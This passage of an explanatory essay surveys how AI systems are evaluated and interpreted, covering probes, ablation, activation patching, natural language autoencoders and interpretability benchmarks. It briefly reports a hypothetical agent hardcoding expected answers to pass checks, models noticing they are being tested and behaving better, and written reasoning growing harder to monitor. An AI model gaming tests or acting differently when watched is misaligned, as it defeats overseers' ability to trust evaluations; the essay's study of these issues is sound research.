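$$\pi(v) = \kappa\, v_1^{\theta_1} v_2^{\theta_2} \cdots v_n^{\theta_n}$$

Here $\kappa$ is a constant, and $\theta_i$ measures how strongly the answer depends on input $i$, with zero meaning that the system ignores it. If an evaluator multiplies each input $v_i$ by some factor $a_i$, the answer changes by a factor $r$, where

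$$\log r = \theta_1 \log a_1 + \theta_2 \log a_2 + \cdots + \theta_n \log a_n$$

Each change to the input gives one equation of this kind. There are $n$ unknown powers, so finding them all takes $n$ independent equations. Multiplying the ruler's distances by ten instead of two gives the same equation in a different form, so a more drastic version of a test cannot replace a different test.

The proof depends on the assumption of fixed powers, under which doubling an input always changes the answer by the same factor. A model that used the ruler only when its labels were plausible would violate this assumption. The result also doesn't show why a system ignores an input, because a model that can't read a ruler would give the same answers as one that can read it but answers as if it couldn't.

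Khanbayov and colleagues tested three models. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the right distance between the marks once in 240 attempts, and two Qwen models never did in 243 attempts each. A system could score one-third without seeing the video, but these models scored far lower because they nearly always gave a round number such as 1 mm. The marks were a sixteenth of an inch apart, or 1.59 mm. The researchers had made the same mistake in an earlier version of their protocol, and found it only when the measured speeds didn't match the physics of falling. When they told the models to ignore the video and always report the true distance, each model scored exactly a third.

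Only the smaller Qwen model was tested with all three kinds of change, and its results did not fit the assumption in the proof. Its average answer fell by about a fifth both when the ruler's distances doubled and when they halved, which could not happen if the answer scaled as a fixed power of those distances. The experiment used 27 videos of one physical set-up, so it shows little about models' visual ability in general. The mathematics applies much more widely, because many evaluations change a single input and draw broad conclusions from the response.

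### Testing how an agent succeeds

An agent leaves a record of its actions as well as a result, so an evaluator can examine how it succeeded. *Position*, a 2026 paper that calls for behavioural tests of AI agents, describes two hypothetical agents that fix the same bug and pass every automatic check. One repairs the faulty logic, while the other writes the expected answers into the code for the cases that had failed. An evaluator could tell them apart by examining the edits.

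In one robotics study, researchers compared neural networks that had learned to walk by trial and error with a simple controller that moves a robot's joints in a fixed rhythm. The controller does not use the robot's sensors, but it was competitive on the usual benchmarks. When the researchers added noise to the sensors, the networks did much worse while the controller kept working, a difference the benchmark scores had not shown.

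Changing a task partway through can also show where a failure begins. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* broke ten visual tasks into steps and gave 12 models right answers, wrong answers or no answers to the earlier steps. Right answers raised average accuracy on tasks that call for reasoning from 41% to 72%. Much of what looked like poor reasoning therefore came from earlier mistakes. In one task, supplying the answer to a single step raised accuracy from 27% to 65%, although models found a different step hardest by itself. Wrong answers also helped ten of the 12 models on the reasoning tasks, perhaps because even a wrong answer shows what kind of step to take.

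All these tests can rule out explanations, but they still rely on behaviour, and two systems can behave identically and work differently inside.

### What a probe can and cannot find

In interpretability research, a *probe* is a small classifier trained to read information from a network's internal activity. While a network processes a sentence, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know if one layer carries information about whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. The researcher runs the network on several thousand sentences, records that layer's activations for each one, and trains the probe to predict "singular" or "plural" from the activations alone. The network does not change during this training. The researcher then tests the probe on activations from new sentences. If it is right 95% of the time, the layer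 contains the information in a form that the probe can read.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field published in November, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that researchers found a great deal of information this way between 2016 and 2019. They caution that researchers still need to think carefully about what such findings show. The network may not use information that a probe can read. BERT, for instance, probably had the information about subjects and objects that it needed to reject misleading sentences, but did not use it.

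Some of the information may not come from training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. A scanner measures activity at thousands of places, and the analysis had not accounted for how many would match by chance. If each of 10,000 places has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false match, we should expect about ten false matches.

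Méloux and colleagues point out that several interpretability methods, including probes, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. A random network still passes on its input in scrambled form, and a probe may learn to unscramble it. This does not make every probe's result false, but an untrained network makes a good control, like the questioner who did not know the answer. If a probe does equally well on trained and untrained networks, its success is not evidence that the trained one has learned anything.

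### Removing parts and swapping activity

Researchers can test whether a network uses a part by removing it and seeing what changes, which they call *ablation*. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) describes how several research groups built systems that used a language model to forecast how measurements would change over time, and other researchers then removed the language model from three of the best-known ones. What remained was far smaller and up to a thousand times faster, and its forecasts were as good or better, so the language model was not the source of the original systems' accuracy.

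Ablation inside a single network is harder to interpret. Removing a part leaves the rest of the network processing combinations of numbers that never occurred in training, so the network may fail for reasons that have little to do with what the part normally does. It may also succeed because another part takes over.

*Activation patching* avoids the first problem by using activity from another run of the same network. Consider the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which a model should complete with "Mary". If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the right answer becomes "John". A researcher runs the model on both sentences and saves the activity of its components. The researcher then reruns the first sentence, but replaces one component's activity with its activity from the second. If the model now answers "John", that component carries information about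 who is giving the apple, and the model uses it. If the answer stays the same, the component probably made little difference here. Supporters of the method value it because every component only takes values that it would really have on some input, as Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB*.

The experiment that swapped addition features in Claude 3.5 Haiku was a similar intervention. Such experiments give much better evidence of how a model works than probes do. They still need controls, since Méloux and colleagues include causal methods among those that can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks. The result also depends on the second input. If the researcher had replaced a name with a random one, the experiment would have tested a different task, distinguishing Mary from a random name.

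### Turning activity into text

A probe can only detect something that a researcher has already thought to look for. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic described a tool without this limit in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A natural language autoencoder is built from two copies of the model under study. One is trained to turn a set of activations into a written description, and the other to turn the description back into activations. The two copies learn together by trial and error, and are rewarded for how closely the reconstructed activations match the originals.

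This training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues nevertheless found that the descriptions became more informative during training in all three models they tested. Some mentioned facts about a user, such as an occupation, that the model could have inferred from the conversation. During checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being tested, though it had not said so. The researchers also supported their case studies with other methods, which was necessary because a description can contain a plausible false detail if the second copy does not use that detail to reconstruct the activations.

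Other tools produce single words instead of sentences. The Jacobian lens lists concepts that a layer of the network seems to represent, using averaged measurements of how small changes in the layer's activity affect later parts of the network. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that an improved version more reliably shows the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning. They ask readers to treat this like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

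The reasoning that many models write out before they answer need not match their internal computation, just as Haiku's account of its addition did not. A model can compute a great deal between one written word and the next. The problem may be growing. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

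### How far the field has got

In a statement published on December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team was changing direction. The team had mainly aimed to break networks into understandable parts and explain how those parts produce behaviour. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now prioritises work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Translating network activity into text has gone better, and Anthropic uses tools that do this in monitors for deployed models. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

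Google DeepMind's team had made a similar decision a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's move from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on specific problems where experiments can show whether a method helps. Barez and colleagues also doubt that current methods are enough for the failures that matter most for safety. They describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow.

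Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, are more hopeful. Many researchers had given up on explaining single neurons because some appeared to respond to several unrelated things. The most famous example, in a network for classifying images, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* blames design faults in early networks and weak tools for studying them. Ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, raised the share of easily interpreted neurons in that network's last layer from almost none to 99% to 100%.

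In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) extend this to language models. They report that neurons respond to few inputs and have roles that can be described briefly. If this holds up, researchers could study a network's neurons directly, without training a second network to untangle them. Cammarata calls the idea a working hypothesis, and the company it comes from has an interest in its being right. Even a good description of every neuron would be incomplete, because a full account also has to explain how the neurons work together.

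### Benchmarks for the methods themselves

When two interpretability methods disagree about the same model, researchers need some way to choose between them. They have increasingly turned to benchmarks. Mueller and colleagues' MIB, short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, has the usual parts, including training data, a secret test set and public leaderboards. One of its two contests is to find a *circuit*, a small set of components and connections that accounts for how a model does a task. The scoring program replaces the activity of everything outside the circuit with activity from another input, then calculates

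$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

$m$ is how strongly the model favors the right answer over the answer that would be right for the other input. The full network is $N$, the circuit is $C$, and $\varnothing$ is the network with every component replaced. If $m$ is 4 for the full network, 0 with every component replaced, and 3.6 for the circuit, $f$ is 0.9. A circuit that contained the whole network would get a perfect score without explaining anything, so the benchmark combines the results for circuits of many sizes.

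MIB's other contest is to find where a model represents a particular concept. Sparse autoencoders, a popular method that trains a second network to separate mixed-up features, did no better than the model's own neurons. That fits the Goodfire view quite well, although methods that learned from labelled examples did better than either.

A benchmark for explanations raises the same questions as any other. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on MIB that attracted only four teams. One entry found circuits by tracing whole paths through a network. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, its circuits matched GPT-2's behaviour almost perfectly, with an average gap of 0.02. In another model, Qwen-2.5, the gap on the same task was 0.57, not far from the 0.72 for randomly chosen components. A method's rank can therefore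 depend on which network it is used to explain. A high score shows that a circuit reproduces a model's preferences on one task, but not necessarily that people understand the model.

Testing methods for finding circuits need not lead to an endless series of benchmarks for benchmarks, because the methods can be checked against a known circuit. Mueller and colleagues trained one network to contain such a circuit, so they could compare each method's answer with the truth. The best method in Arad and colleagues' results rated a connection from the true circuit above one from outside it 81% of the time. Most benchmarks lack a fixed point like this, which serves the same purpose as the freezing point of water for thermometers. However, a network built around a known circuit may be much tidier than one that developed its own.

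Some neuroscientists want to judge models against the brain instead. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose that a model should pass only if its behaviour is like an animal's or a person's and its internal activity differs from a brain's by no more than one brain's differs from another's. Some models reach about 90% of that standard for an area of the macaque brain that helps to recognise objects, but models do much worse on an area at the front of the brain. The test is sensible for a model of the brain, but it would be too strict as a test of ability, because Block's Martians would fail it despite being intelligent.

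### Is prediction enough?

Someone who only wants to know what a model will do may doubt that looking inside is worth the trouble. A hospital choosing a speech recognition program will learn more from trying it on its own doctors' recordings than from a diagram of the program's circuits. Doctors also rely on trials to judge drugs that they only partly understand. Interpretability researchers themselves judge an explanation largely by whether it predicts how the model will behave when they interfere with it, so it may be simpler to aim for prediction directly.

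For most uses of AI, this is a strong argument. *Position* accepts part of it, describing competition on scores as effective when the score identifies the property people care about. But it replies that knowing an agent's process is often the most reliable guide to what will happen when conditions change. It offers no measurements to support this, and running a broader set of behavioural tests may often take less work. Still, knowing the process can sometimes reveal failures that no test has covered, as with the shop till that looks up its totals.

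The comparison with drugs also fails when a model can recognise a test, since a drug acts the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial. In Anthropic's existing tests for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against its developers' intentions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 0%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model had become better at noticing that it was being tested. When researchers weakened the internal activity associated with noticing, the rate rose to about 8%. The true rate may be different, because they had only partly removed the model's awareness. They also still had to measure the rate by observing the model's behaviour.
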